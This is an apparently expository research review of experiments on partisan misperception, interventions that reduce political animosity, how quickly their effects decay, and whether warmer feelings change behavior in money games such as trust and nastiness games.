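The format of the question matters too. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, suspected that asking people to place "the average Republican" on a scale brings a stereotype to mind. Instead, they gave participants 20 tokens, each representing one party member, to spread along an 11-point scale for abortion, border control or gun control. To check that participants understood the task, they had some do the same for baseball fans' opinions of their own teams and Canadians' preferences between blue and pink. The answers looked sensible, with the fans' opinions clustered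 near one end of the scale and the color preferences spread widely around the middle.

Estimates made with tokens were less polarized. When one group of participants gave a single estimate for each party, the perceived gap between the parties was 5.7 to 6.4 points. With tokens, it was 4.8 to 5.2. The real gap was 3.0 to 3.7. People tended to place their most extreme tokens first, which fits the idea that a quick answer reflects whichever party members come to mind most easily.

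In a separate sample of 2,069 people, matched to the population, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl found that partisans did not consistently overestimate how extreme the average opponent was. Democrats' average error about Republicans was −0.07 points, and Republicans' about Democrats was 0.02. They argue that older studies of perceived polarization may have measured stereotypes, but their own comparison of single estimates and tokens supports a weaker conclusion. Using the midpoint of each range, the single estimates overshot the real gap by about 2.7 points and the tokens by about 1.65, so the tokens removed only about 40 percent of the exaggeration in that sample. They also found that many people were badly wrong, but in opposite directions, so their errors largely cancelled out in the average.

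They did find that people consistently think each party is far more uniform than it is. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' attitudes by 1.46 points, and Republicans underestimated Democrats' by 1.59, so the real spread was more than twice what they imagined. People were almost as wrong about their own party. Those who saw more diversity in the out-party also felt warmer toward it and more comfortable socializing with its supporters, even after controlling for how extreme they thought it was. A chatbot or feed that reduced only the perceived gap between the parties' averages would not correct this mistake.

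Another possible explanation is that people misjudge numbers in general. For example, people unsure of a small percentage often guess too high. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl found that people with the best numerical skills placed the party averages about half a point closer to the truth than people with the worst, but were no better at judging diversity. Lees and Cikara have stronger evidence against a general problem with scales. When they rewrote their scenarios so that one party's action benefited the other, people predicted the reactions accurately using the same kind of slider.

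However, some of the negativity has little to do with opponents. Lees and Cikara found that people also overestimated how negatively another member of their own party would react to the out-party's behavior. Depending on the question, this overestimate accounts for between a third and just under half of the exaggeration about the out-party, on the scale of their statistical model. People seem to think almost everyone is angrier about politics than they are themselves.

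### Partisan cheering, and paying for accuracy

Some respondents may know that their answer is too harsh and give it anyway to support their own side. This can't fully explain the exaggeration, because Lees and Cikara also described a conflict between "Party A" and "Party B" without identifying either one. People predicting Party B's reaction had no side to support, yet they exaggerated about as much as people who knew which party they were judging.

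Paying for correct answers tests for cheering more directly. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl offered some participants money for placing their tokens accurately. This made the average positions less extreme by up to 1.78 points in some cases and made almost no difference in others. It didn't change how diverse participants thought the parties were, so cheering is not a good explanation for their errors about that diversity.

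*Experimental measurement of misperception in political beliefs* paid participants a small amount for every answer and asked them to estimate the probability that a particular person, drawn at random from the American National Election Studies, had voted for a given candidate in 2016. Their beliefs were less biased than those in earlier research. The payment may explain only part of the difference, since judging one real person is a different task from judging a whole party.

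In other areas, the effect of payment for accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* found that it cut the partisan divide in which news stories people believed by about 30 percent. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, found that it cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations by about 70 percent. But *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports that substantial bias remained even when mistakes cost participants money. These experiments concerned news and prices, so the percentages may not carry over to beliefs about opponents. A smaller gap doesn't prove that people had been cheering for their party either, because money also makes people think harder. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, shrank partisan gaps in political knowledge by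 roughly 40 percent by removing only the features of the questions that encouraged guessing.

Mernyk and colleagues did not pay respondents for accurate answers. Respondents very probably overestimated the other side's support for violence, but the size of the overestimate is much less certain than a figure like 442 percent suggests.

### What happens when people learn the truth

If exaggerated beliefs cause hostility, correcting them should reduce it. In their last experiment, Lees and Cikara showed some of the 1,122 participants how the out-party had really reacted, next to what those participants had predicted. These participants then agreed 4 points less, on a 100-point scale, that the out-party was being deliberately obstructive. The effect was larger for those whose predictions had been further off, as expected if the correction worked by changing beliefs. A week later, 73 percent of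 participants responded to a follow-up, which detected no effect but was probably too small to rule one out.

Mernyk and colleagues got a stronger result with the same technique. They report that showing people the other side's real answers lowered their own support for violence by 34 percent, and that an effect remained a month later in a related experiment on willingness to take part in violence. Support was low to begin with, so the absolute change was small; a 34 percent drop would take an average of 10 down to 6.6. The correction did not change affective polarization, so a builder who evaluated it with a feeling thermometer would have concluded that it did nothing.

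Voelkel and colleagues (2024) ran a very large experiment comparing ways to reduce partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes, including several that corrected misperceptions. One of the researchers told the Niskanen Center that correcting misperceptions was the most effective strategy they found for improving democratic attitudes.

Other researchers are much more skeptical of correcting misperceptions. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information, which people often encounter outside experiments. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 67 statistical tests from eight papers and judged the evidence for corrections weak. Its own experiments,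 with 2,846 participants, changed people's beliefs about the out-party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on participants' animosity, support for violence or own support for undemocratic practices.

They also followed 9,810 people over time and found that individuals' perceptions of the out-party varied a lot. They infer that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to cause much hostility, and that ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of most corrections within a month. This fluctuation is a problem for using perceptions as a target, but it does not quite prove that the beliefs are weak, because careless answers would also vary from one survey to the next. Comparisons between people can also mislead. *Why partisans feel hated* points out that posting about politics, for example, may be unrelated to feeling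 hated when researchers compare different people, but go together with it when they follow one person over time.

The disagreement arises partly because researchers correct different beliefs and hope to change different outcomes. Telling people that their opponents reject violence seems to reduce their own support for violence, at least when nobody is telling them the opposite. There is little reason to expect the same effect from telling them that Republicans are less wealthy than they thought. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) add that researchers still know little about how the design of a correction affects its success. This will matter if chatbots deliver corrections (a later section covers those experiments).

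People may also need correcting about their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports You and Lee's finding that partisans overestimate how much their own party expects them to dislike the other one. Correcting this belief lowered affective polarization in a pilot experiment. A system designed to reduce hostility would miss this pressure from people's own side if it measured only their beliefs about opponents.

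On social media, people's false beliefs may be reasonable conclusions from what they see. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models users who decide whether to post and how heated to be. Heated posts from opponents make posting less attractive, so moderates stop posting and the visible discussion becomes more extreme, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A user shown one accurate survey result would still see many posts that contradict it.

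### Four things called understanding

People can know what their opponents want without understanding them. In the cycle-lane example from the start of this report, a driver could know that the cyclists want exactly 25 parking spaces but not know why. Researchers use "understanding" to mean at least four things, which differ in who scores them and what counts as success.

| What researchers measure | Who scores it | Standard |
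|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the other side's views | Researchers | The other side's own survey answers |
| Ability to state the other side's case | Ideally, members of that side | Whether they would accept the speaker as one of them |
| Feeling understood | The person on the receiving end | That person's own impression |
| Receptive language | Readers, or software trained on readers' ratings | Whether the wording sounds open to opposing views |

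The measures of perceived polarization above all belong to the first row. The second row is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named in 2011. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, by having, for example, a socialist try to pass for a libertarian by answering questions as a libertarian would. This is more demanding than a survey question because a person has to know the other side's reasons and how its members talk about them.

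### An experiment with the Ideological Turing Test

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into a game to see whether playing it would reduce hostility. Their 203 participants, mostly students at a large American public university, first gave their opinions on issues such as abortion law. All were willing to discuss at least one issue they had an opinion on. At the session, each participant was randomly assigned to defend either their real position or the opposite one.

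In the debate version, 151 people prepared for 25 minutes and then argued in pairs for another 25 in an anonymous chat. Both members of each pair held the same view, but one pretended to disagree. In the writing version, the other 52 people wrote an essay instead. Other participants then judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. To earn the main bonus, worth up to $24, a player had to convince most of the judges on both counts.

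Gamba and colleagues used a feeling thermometer to measure participants' warmth toward someone who disagreed with them on the issue, and a five-point scale to measure opinions. They took both measurements before the session, right after it, and two to six weeks later.

Right after the session, people who had written an essay for the other side felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer toward opponents, and those who had debated for the other side felt 0.26 warmer. By the follow-up, the writers' gain had disappeared (−0.15), but the debaters were still 0.37 warmer than at the start. Gamba and colleagues conclude that debating from the other side's perspective makes the improvement last.

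However, those figures compare people with their earlier selves, and the experiment had no untreated control group. People were randomly assigned to argue for the other side or for their own, so a better test is whether those who argued for the other side changed more. The table shows that difference in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A difference is not statistically significant if its interval includes zero.

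| Extra change from arguing the other side | Right after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, writing | 0.55 (0.05 to 1.06) | −0.15 (−0.84 to 0.53) |
| Warmth, debate | 0.11 (−0.18 to 0.39) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.56) |
| Opinion, writing | 0.78 (0.37 to 1.19) | 0.78 (0.27 to 1.29) |
| Opinion, debate | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.66) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.50) |

By this test, arguing for the other side had no detectable effect on warmth weeks later in either version. The debaters' lasting gain may be real, but it could also have come from taking part in a civil debate on any side, or from something that happened on campus in the meantime. Debate is even harder to compare with writing, because the writing sessions were a year later and their two groups had only 27 and 25 people. The evidence that people's opinions moved is better, at least for writing, where the difference was as large at the follow-up as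 right after the session.

People whom the judges found authentic did not warm to their opponents any more than people who failed to convince the judges. The estimated difference was −0.12 standard deviations right after the session, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.28, so a modest link in either direction is still possible. Those who won on both counts changed their opinions slightly less than the others. Gamba and colleagues therefore caution against optimizing for persuasive victories or for seeming authentic. An AI tutor that trained people to pass the test might improve their performance without changing their feelings toward their opponents.

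The experiment also used a weaker standard than Caplan's idea calls for. The judges were other participants from the same session, who did not necessarily hold the view a player was imitating, and it is easier to pass for a pro-life activist among people who aren't activists themselves. Players could use language models to prepare. A convincing performance might therefore be partly due to the software or to the judges' ignorance. It may also be hard to get people to repeat the activity, since an estimated 20 to 36 percent, depending on the version, would probably or definitely take part again without payment.

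### Feeling understood without being understood

Researchers measure felt understanding by asking people whether the other group understands them. *They Just Don't Understand Us* (Livingstone, Fernández Rodríguez and Rothers, 2020) defined it as the belief that an out-group understands and accepts one's own group's perspective. In studies of Scotland's place in the United Kingdom and of the Brexit referendum, it predicted trust and political separatism. Felt understanding is clearly worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether the out-group actually understands, for example whether the English can explain what the Scots want.

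Measures of receptive language are even further removed from the other person's views, because they assess only wording. *Conversational Receptiveness* (Yeomans et al., 2020) had people rate replies to opposing opinions, then trained an algorithm to recognize the language they found receptive, such as acknowledging the other person's point and hedging one's own claims. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

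Two of their other results show that impressions can differ from what they are supposed to reflect. When government executives discussed contentious policies, the ones whom their partners and the algorithm rated as receptive were the ones people wanted as teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this, so people are poor judges of how open they seem. In another experiment, readers found writers more persuasive and more attractive to work with when the writers followed a short "recipe" for receptive wording. The recipe taught them how to phrase a reply but nothing about what their opponents believed. Language models are very good at following such recipes, and a later section discusses what happens when a system is rewarded for making people feel understood.

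The mismatch also occurs when people try to understand someone else. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which they told some participants to take another person's perspective, then tested how well they could predict that person's emotions, preferences or attitudes. Most people expected the instruction to help. It did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything slightly reduced it, although it sometimes made participants more confident. Participants did become more accurate in a final experiment that allowed them to ask the other person. The experiments were not about politics, where stereotypes could make imagining another person's perspective even less accurate.

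## How long do reductions in hostility last?

Reductions in hostility usually last for days. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies of American partisans. The treatments included corrections of false beliefs, conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. On average they reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, a release from Westwood's university, Dartmouth, adds that 75 percent of the reduction disappeared after one week, which leaves about 1.4 points. If the second week removed the same share, about 0.3 points would remain.

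According to the release, animosity rose 7 percent between the 2016 and 2020 elections, so the average treatment undid about three-quarters of that rise for a few days. The estimate of decay comes only from studies that measured people again, which experiments on contact between groups rarely do.

### Stacking and repeating treatments

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found in two experiments that giving people more treatment did not make reductions in hostility substantially larger or more durable. In one, 3,500 respondents received several treatments in a single sitting. In the other, more than 5,000 received repeated treatments over time as "booster shots".

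The stacking result is more surprising, because the effects of a video about likeable opponents and a correction of false beliefs should roughly add up if the two work in separate ways. Perhaps most treatments change people's answers in much the same way, or perhaps people will only change an answer so much in one sitting.

The booster result is less surprising given how fast the effects decay. Suppose that every weekly dose worked as well as the first and that each week removed 75 percent of whatever had built up. The reduction right after a dose would eventually settle at

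5.4 / (1 − 0.25) = 7.2 points

and fall to 1.8 before the next one. Even boosters that never lost their power would therefore add less than two points to the peak. Doses would have to come much closer together to accumulate, as they might in a social media feed (a later section covers those experiments).

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood conclude that lasting depolarization will probably require changing how political elites behave and the incentives that reward conflict. They may be right, but their experiments did not test this, and the failure of short treatments is no evidence that reforming elites would work better.

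However, the Rooney Center's *New Article Published by Matt Hall and Brittany Solomon* (2025) reports that three brief treatments over a week reduced animosity for at least a month in an experiment by Hall, Solomon and colleagues. The treatments showed supporters of the two parties interacting positively, learning each other's real views and discovering similarities. Participants also felt less animosity toward a particular out-party member whom they knew and had specified beforehand. Because they had a specific person in mind, this reduction can't come from picturing a milder member of the party.

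Some of the conflict may come from different definitions of "lasting." *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, included a follow-up survey of 8,644 people about two weeks later, covering ten of the treatments, including the seven that had reduced animosity most. Six of the ten still had a statistically significant effect, but on average only 32 percent of the original reduction remained. The most effective treatment, a video of British pairs who bonded despite political disagreements, had reduced animosity by 10.5 points. At the average rate of decay, that reduction would have shrunk to about 3.4 points.

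### Conversations, measured again

Talking to a real opponent might be expected to have a more lasting effect than watching a video. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about twelve minutes about their idea of a perfect day. All 478 people in the first experiment talked to an opponent, but only the treatment group learned beforehand which party their partner felt closer to. Both groups had the same kind of conversation, so its pleasantness alone can't explain a difference between them.

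Right after the call, the treatment group felt 9 degrees warmer toward out-party voters than the control group did (*d* = 0.34), a difference Santoro and Broockman equate to more than two decades of rising polarization. Three months later, the difference was −0.02 standard deviations. The treatment group had also become more likely to believe that the other side respected theirs (*d* = 0.45), but that gain did not last either, so a target based on this belief would also have captured only a temporary change. In a second experiment, with 338 people, conversations about a perfect day again increased warmth (*d* = 0.41). Conversations about what people liked about their own party, or disliked about the other one, had no significant effect on warmth.

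Because the only follow-up was at three months, we can't tell whether the warmer feelings lasted three days or ten weeks. The sample may also have been too small to detect a small effect that remained at that point.

A British experiment measured its effects sooner. De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution. Each person could see the other's party and opinion throughout. The table shows the effects on 11-point scales.

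| Outcome | Right after | Two to three weeks later (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for out-party voters | 1.19 | 0.19 (−0.12 to 0.49) |
| Comfort with out-party friends | 0.50 | −0.12 (−0.53 to 0.29) |
| Willingness to discuss politics with them | 1.19 | 0.53 (0.12 to 0.94) |

About 16 percent of the gain in sympathy remained, though the interval is compatible with anything from none to about 40 percent. For willingness to discuss politics, 45 percent of the gain remained. One possible reason is that participants had learned that such discussions are less unpleasant than they had feared, and a specific fact like that is easier to retain than a feeling.

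These later figures are less reliable than the immediate ones. The organization that owned the chat platform wanted everyone to have a discussion, so the control group had theirs right after answering the first survey. No untreated group was left by the follow-up, so De Jong had to compare the treatment group's later answers with the control group's earlier ones, and anything that happened in between could have affected the result. The experiment began in June 2022, and Boris Johnson announced his resignation as Conservative leader on 7 July, which could well have changed how Labour voters felt about Conservatives.

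Tausch, Birtel and colleagues (2024), in *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers*, also found a short-term reduction in hostility. They assigned 60 Leaver-Remainer pairs to a guided conversation about Brexit or to one with the same structure and tone on an unrelated subject.

### What the longer-lasting effects have in common

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 experiments on policy opinions and asked people the same questions again about ten days later. On average, 44 percent of the original effect remained.

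Coppock's theory is that a survey answer is a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind:

answer = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* is a consideration and each *w* is its weight at that moment. Suppose a voter's thermometer rating of the out-party starts from 50. A rude senator counts for −60 with a weight of 0.5, and a kind colleague counts for +40 with a weight of 0.25, so the rating is 50 − 30 + 10 = 30. A touching video about opponents might remind the voter of the colleague and double the colleague's weight, which raises the rating to 40. Within days the weight returns to 0.25 and the rating to 30. Now suppose the voter learns instead that nearly all opponents reject violence. This adds a new consideration, worth +20 with a weight of 0.5, which also raises the rating to 40. As the news ages, its weight might fall to 0.25, but the voter still knows it, so the rating settles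 at 35.

The results fit this fairly well. Treatments that Coppock expected to act mainly by bringing existing considerations to mind kept 18 percent of their effect, while those that gave people new information kept 58 percent. Mixed cases kept 34 percent. In his experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, 52 percent of the effect remained after ten days and 50 percent after thirty, so nearly all the decay happened in the first ten days.

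However, sorting treatments into these categories requires judgment. Coppock classed a statement of the consensus among economists as a reminder of the "correct" answer, but many people would call it information. Only 15 percent of its effect lasted, so reclassifying it as information would weaken the pattern. Effects on opinions about the minimum wage may also fade at a different rate from effects on dislike of a group.

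The evidence on hostility is mixed. Mernyk and colleagues' correction of beliefs about violence, which still had an effect after a month, fits the theory. The megastudy, in which corrections did especially well at improving democratic attitudes, fits it less well: only 7 percent of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained after two weeks. (The researchers had chosen most of the re-tested treatments for their effect on animosity, so this figure may not be a fair test of corrections.)

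Voelkel and colleagues suggest that larger effects are more likely to endure, while Coppock found no relationship between the initial size of an effect and the share that remained. Both can be true, because a larger effect can stay statistically significant after decaying at the same rate as a smaller one. If every treatment keeps a third of its effect, a 9-point effect falls to 3 points, which a large survey will detect, and a 3-point effect falls to 1 point, which it may well miss.

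Repetition can slow the decay for a while. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. A week after treatment, 83 percent of the effect remained among people who received three messages, compared with 32 percent among those who received one. But three messages did not persuade people more in absolute terms, and their advantage in durability had disappeared after eight weeks. A builder who looked only at the percentage remaining after a week would have greatly overrated the repeated messages.

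### Why the scores fall back

The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk thinks most of these treatments never changed anyone's underlying attitude. In *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), he argues that they probably made certain considerations easier to recall for a moment, after which people returned to dispositions they had formed early in life. That would explain the rapid decay, but his title is too strong, given the month-long effects that Hall, Solomon and colleagues found.

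Santoro and Broockman expected their effect to fade partly because participants would return to the social surroundings that had polarized them. But the control group is exposed to hostile politics too, so the effect would disappear only if the treated group lost more warmth toward the other party than the control group did. This might happen because the control group has little warmth left to lose.

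Alternatively, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In that case their attitudes never changed, and the score dropped back once they no longer felt pressure to please.

These explanations predict different patterns in follow-up data:

| Explanation | Separate survey later the same day | Following weeks | Who loses the effect fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different things came to mind | Much of the effect remains | Fades within days, but a short reminder restores it | Little difference between people |
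| Hostile politics wore it away | Nearly all of it remains | Fades gradually, and faster during a campaign | People who see the most political content |
| Participants were pleasing the researchers | Little or none remains | Reappears if the same researchers ask again | People who guessed the purpose |

A researcher could test the second explanation by randomly assigning some participants to avoid political news for two weeks. If the effect lasted longer in that group, hostile politics would be at least part of the reason it fades.

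Neither Santoro and Broockman nor de Jong ran a separate survey on the same day, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They did check whether participants were simply rating everyone higher. Participants' warmth toward their own party did not rise in the American experiment, and sympathy for the Greens and Liberal Democrats hardly changed in the British one. This doesn't rule out the third explanation, because a Labour voter who wanted to please a researcher after talking with a Conservative would raise their rating of Conservatives in particular.

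### How to run a follow-up

A follow-up needs at least two measurements, one within the first week and another after a month or more. The first shows how much of the reduction in hostility remains while it is fading fastest, and the second shows whether any remains once the fading levels off. Researchers should fix both dates in advance so that they can't choose whichever date looks best.

The follow-up survey should look unrelated to the treatment. De Jong titled his "brief survey on politics and society", which didn't reveal the connection. Having another organization send the survey would be safer still. People may also repeat an earlier answer because they remember it, which makes an effect look more durable than it is. Coppock tested for this in some of his experiments by randomly varying whether the answer options ran across or down the page, and the layout made a negligible difference.

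The control group has to remain untreated until the last survey, which was not possible in de Jong's experiment.

Dropouts are the hardest problem. Suppose a treatment has no lasting effect, and half of each group rates the out-party at 10 while the other half rates it at 40. The true average is 25 in both groups. If everyone in the control group returns, but 30 percent of the people in the treatment group who would have answered 10 get fed up with the study and drop out, the treatment group's average rises to 27.6. The treatment then appears to have a lasting effect of 2.6 points, which is larger than what remains of most real effects.

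Researchers should therefore report how many people returned from each group and whether they differed at the start. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, the treatment group was slightly more likely to return, though a test found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. Coppock calculated both the immediate and the later effect using only people who answered both surveys, and then divided one by the other:

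share remaining = later effect / immediate effect

This prevents a change in who answers from being mistaken for a change in attitude. It still assumes that the treatment did not affect who came back. The ratio is also very unstable when the immediate effect is close to zero, so it is best reported with both effects and their margins of error.

### How the date decides which treatment wins

Suppose a developer is choosing among three treatments. A is an emotional video that raises warmth by 9 points and loses 75 percent of its remaining effect each week. B is a conversation that raises warmth by 4 points and loses 20 percent of its remaining effect each week. C is a correction that raises warmth by 3 points. Half of that gain fades as fast as the video's effect, and the other half stays.

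| Time of measurement | A (video) | B (conversation) | C (correction) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| One week | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | B |
| Four weeks | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | B |
| Twelve weeks | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | C |

B overtakes A on the fifth day. B's total gain in warmth over the whole period, measured as extra points multiplied by the time they last, is almost three times A's. A system that optimizes for the immediate score would still select A every time and then search for similar treatments.

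Measuring later costs much more because the remaining effect is smaller and takes more people to detect. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 340 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5.4-point effect. To detect the 1.4 points that remain after a week, it needs more than 5,000 in each group, before allowing for dropouts. Collecting ratings before the treatment as well reduces both numbers, but an effect a quarter the size still takes about sixteen times as many people to detect. A developer who wants quick feedback from a small sample will be strongly tempted to use the immediate score, which favors treatment A.

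## When people feel warmer toward opponents, do they treat them differently?

People who feel warmer toward opponents do treat them differently to some extent. After a treatment that reduces hostility, people tend to give opponents slightly more money in experiments and to say they would mind their company less. In the United States, their views on opponents' democratic rights mostly stay the same, although a similar treatment shifted those views in a few other countries. Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey answers and games with small stakes, so it shows little about how people treat the opponents they live and work with.

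### What it costs to treat an opponent well

People can easily claim in a survey to be fairer than they are, since they lose nothing by saying so. Researchers therefore often use games with real money. The games differ mainly in what a participant gives up by treating an opponent well.

| Test | What the participant decides | Cost of treating the opponent well |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Whether they would befriend or hire an opponent | Nothing, and the answer affects nobody |
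| Dictator game | How much of a sum to give an opponent, who has no say | Every cent they give |
| Trust game, first player | Whether to send money to an opponent, who may return some | The money, if the opponent keeps it |
| Trust game, second player | Whether to reward an opponent who sent money | The extra money they could have kept |
| Nastiness game | Whether an opponent who sent money gets anything back | Nothing |
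| Joy-of-destruction game | How much of their own money to spend on reducing an opponent's earnings | Nothing, because only harm costs money |

Someone who gives an opponent little in an economic game may just be selfish, so researchers also check how people treat their own side or a stranger in the same game. *Tribalism in America* did this with 1,210 Americans in May 2019 and found that partisan bias in such games had grown since the Obama years. *Divided We Unite* (Hahm, Hilpert and König, 2023) used dictator and trust games in Europe, where two players' parties may be governing together in a coalition.

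Other tests look for discrimination in ordinary decisions. In a hiring test, researchers send employers similar applications with different clues to the applicant's party, such as work on a campaign, and count the replies. An employer who discriminates risks losing the better candidate. Iyengar and Westwood found in 2015 that Americans discriminated by party about as much as by race.

Researchers have also observed contact directly. Santoro and Broockman cite evidence that Americans cut short Thanksgiving dinners with people from the other party and avoid dating them. In the Thanksgiving study, Chen and Rohla (2018) used phone locations to estimate how long guests stayed, and election results from their home precincts to guess their politics. Leaving a family dinner early is an act with real consequences, but guests may leave because they dislike their relatives' politics or because they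 are tired of arguing. Comparing dinners also can't show whether guests would stay longer if they felt warmer toward the other party. To test that, researchers have to change people's feelings and then see what they do.

### Money games before the 2024 election

*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments conducted in August and September 2024 with a total of 1,842 Democrats and Republicans.

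In the first, 346 people played a trust game. The first player had $2.50 and could keep it or send it to the second player. A second player who received the money could either give both players $3.75 or keep $11 and leave the first player with nothing. Everyone played both roles with an anonymous stranger, a supporter of their own party and a supporter of the other party, making six decisions in all. The researchers paid one participant in ten for one of these decisions. If all six were equally likely to be chosen, each had a 1-in-60 chance of counting, so giving up the extra $7.25 cost a second player about 12 cents on average. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research in which paying only some participants made little difference to how people played.

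As first players, 63.3 percent sent the money when their partner was from their own party, compared with 44.5 percent when the partner was an opponent. As second players, 33.5 percent kept everything when paired with someone from their own party, and 53.5 percent did when paired with an opponent. Second players treated strangers about as well as members of their own party, so they were penalizing opponents rather than rewarding allies. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly.

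Refusing to trust an opponent isn't necessarily hostile, though. On average, sending the money pays only if at least two-thirds of second players share:

break-even share = 2.50 / 3.75 = 67 percent

Only 46.5 percent of second players shared with an opponent, so a first player who cared only about money should have kept it. Participants expected just 24.6 percent of opponents to share. They were right to expect less from opponents, as Fetchenhauer and colleagues write, but their estimate was 22 points too low. Their estimate for their own party was also about 17 points too low, so much of the error was general cynicism.

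*Hate Trumps Love* (Dimant, 2021) attributes much of partisans' uncooperative behavior to pessimistic expectations of the other side. *Political partisanship and perceived partisan threat relate to simple trust decisions* (Cassidy, Rasool and colleagues, 2026) links people's willingness to trust to how threatening they find opponents. If expectations matter this much, a treatment could make people like their opponents more without making them more willing to trust those opponents.

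The second experiment, which Fetchenhauer and colleagues call the nastiness game, removed the second player's financial reason to be unfair. The first player again chose whether to send $2.50. The second player then kept the $2.50 either way, and decided only whether the first player got $3.75 or nothing. Among 494 participants, 8.1 percent gave nothing to someone from their own party, but 34.0 percent gave nothing to an opponent.

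Many of these people thought they were doing the right thing. Before choosing, participants rated what they *should* do, from 1 (give nothing) to 7 (pay the other player). Among those who then gave an opponent nothing, the most common rating was 1, chosen by 45.8 percent. Because this is less than half, Fetchenhauer and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people discriminated "with full conviction". Still, if a large minority thinks it has a duty to treat opponents unfairly, making opponents more likeable may not be enough to stop the unfair treatment.

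### Does a friendly video make people fairer?

The third experiment tested this with 1,002 people. About half first watched a four-minute video in which British pairs build a bar together, discover that they disagree about politics, and stay to talk over a beer. This video reduced hostility most in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues. Everyone then played the nastiness game.

| Outcome | No video | Video | Significant? |
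|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for opponents (1 to 7) | 2.92 | 3.11 | Yes (*d* = 0.14) |
| Sent money to an opponent | 54.9% | 58.6% | No |
| Gave an opponent nothing back | 28.5% | 21.9% | Yes |
| Difference between how well people thought they should treat each party (in scale points) | 1.03 | 0.82 | No |

Fetchenhauer and colleagues counted participants as discriminating if they paid a partner from their own party but not an opponent. The odds of discriminating were 24 percent lower in the video group, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95 percent interval runs from 44 percent lower to 3 percent higher). The researchers conclude that the video made people like opponents more but did not reduce discrimination.

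The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The interval is consistent with a substantial reduction in discrimination and with none. Harmful choices also fell from 28.5 to 21.9 percent, a drop of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, which is about as large as the gain in liking (roughly 0.14). A fairer reading is that the video slightly improved feelings and slightly reduced willingness to harm opponents, while its effects on trust and on discrimination between the parties remain uncertain.

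It is unclear why the video raised liking so little when it had reduced hostility by 0.53 standard deviations in the megastudy. The two studies measured feelings differently, and the approaching election may have hardened people's attitudes. In the game, the researchers truthfully told people in the video group that their partner had watched it too. Some participants may have been kinder because they thought a partner who had just seen a video about getting along deserved it, and they might not be as kind to opponents who hadn't seen it.

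### Does the thermometer predict generosity?

The megastudy is better evidence on this question because it used the same money game to test 25 treatments on 32,059 people. Participants received 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the average treatment raised this by 2.2 cents. Voelkel and colleagues calculated their hostility score by averaging the game with the feeling thermometer, so the 10.5-point reduction from the British video partly reflects behavior.

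Across the 25 treatments, those that raised thermometer ratings most also tended to raise giving most (the two effects correlated at 0.83). This supports using the thermometer as a proxy, but such a correlation doesn't establish that one outcome can substitute for the other (a later section explains the formal test). The game was also in the same survey as the thermometer, and a participant who wanted to please the researchers could do so by giving up a couple of cents.

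*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier set of experiments on a total of 8,385 people, found one case in which warmer feelings did not bring better behavior. It tested three treatments. One asked participants to write about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected, another corrected their beliefs about opponents' policy views, and the third showed them a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain. All three made people 2 to 4 points warmer toward opponents, and people generally behaved better in the money games too. But the correction had no effect on how much of their own money people would spend to reduce an opponent's earnings.

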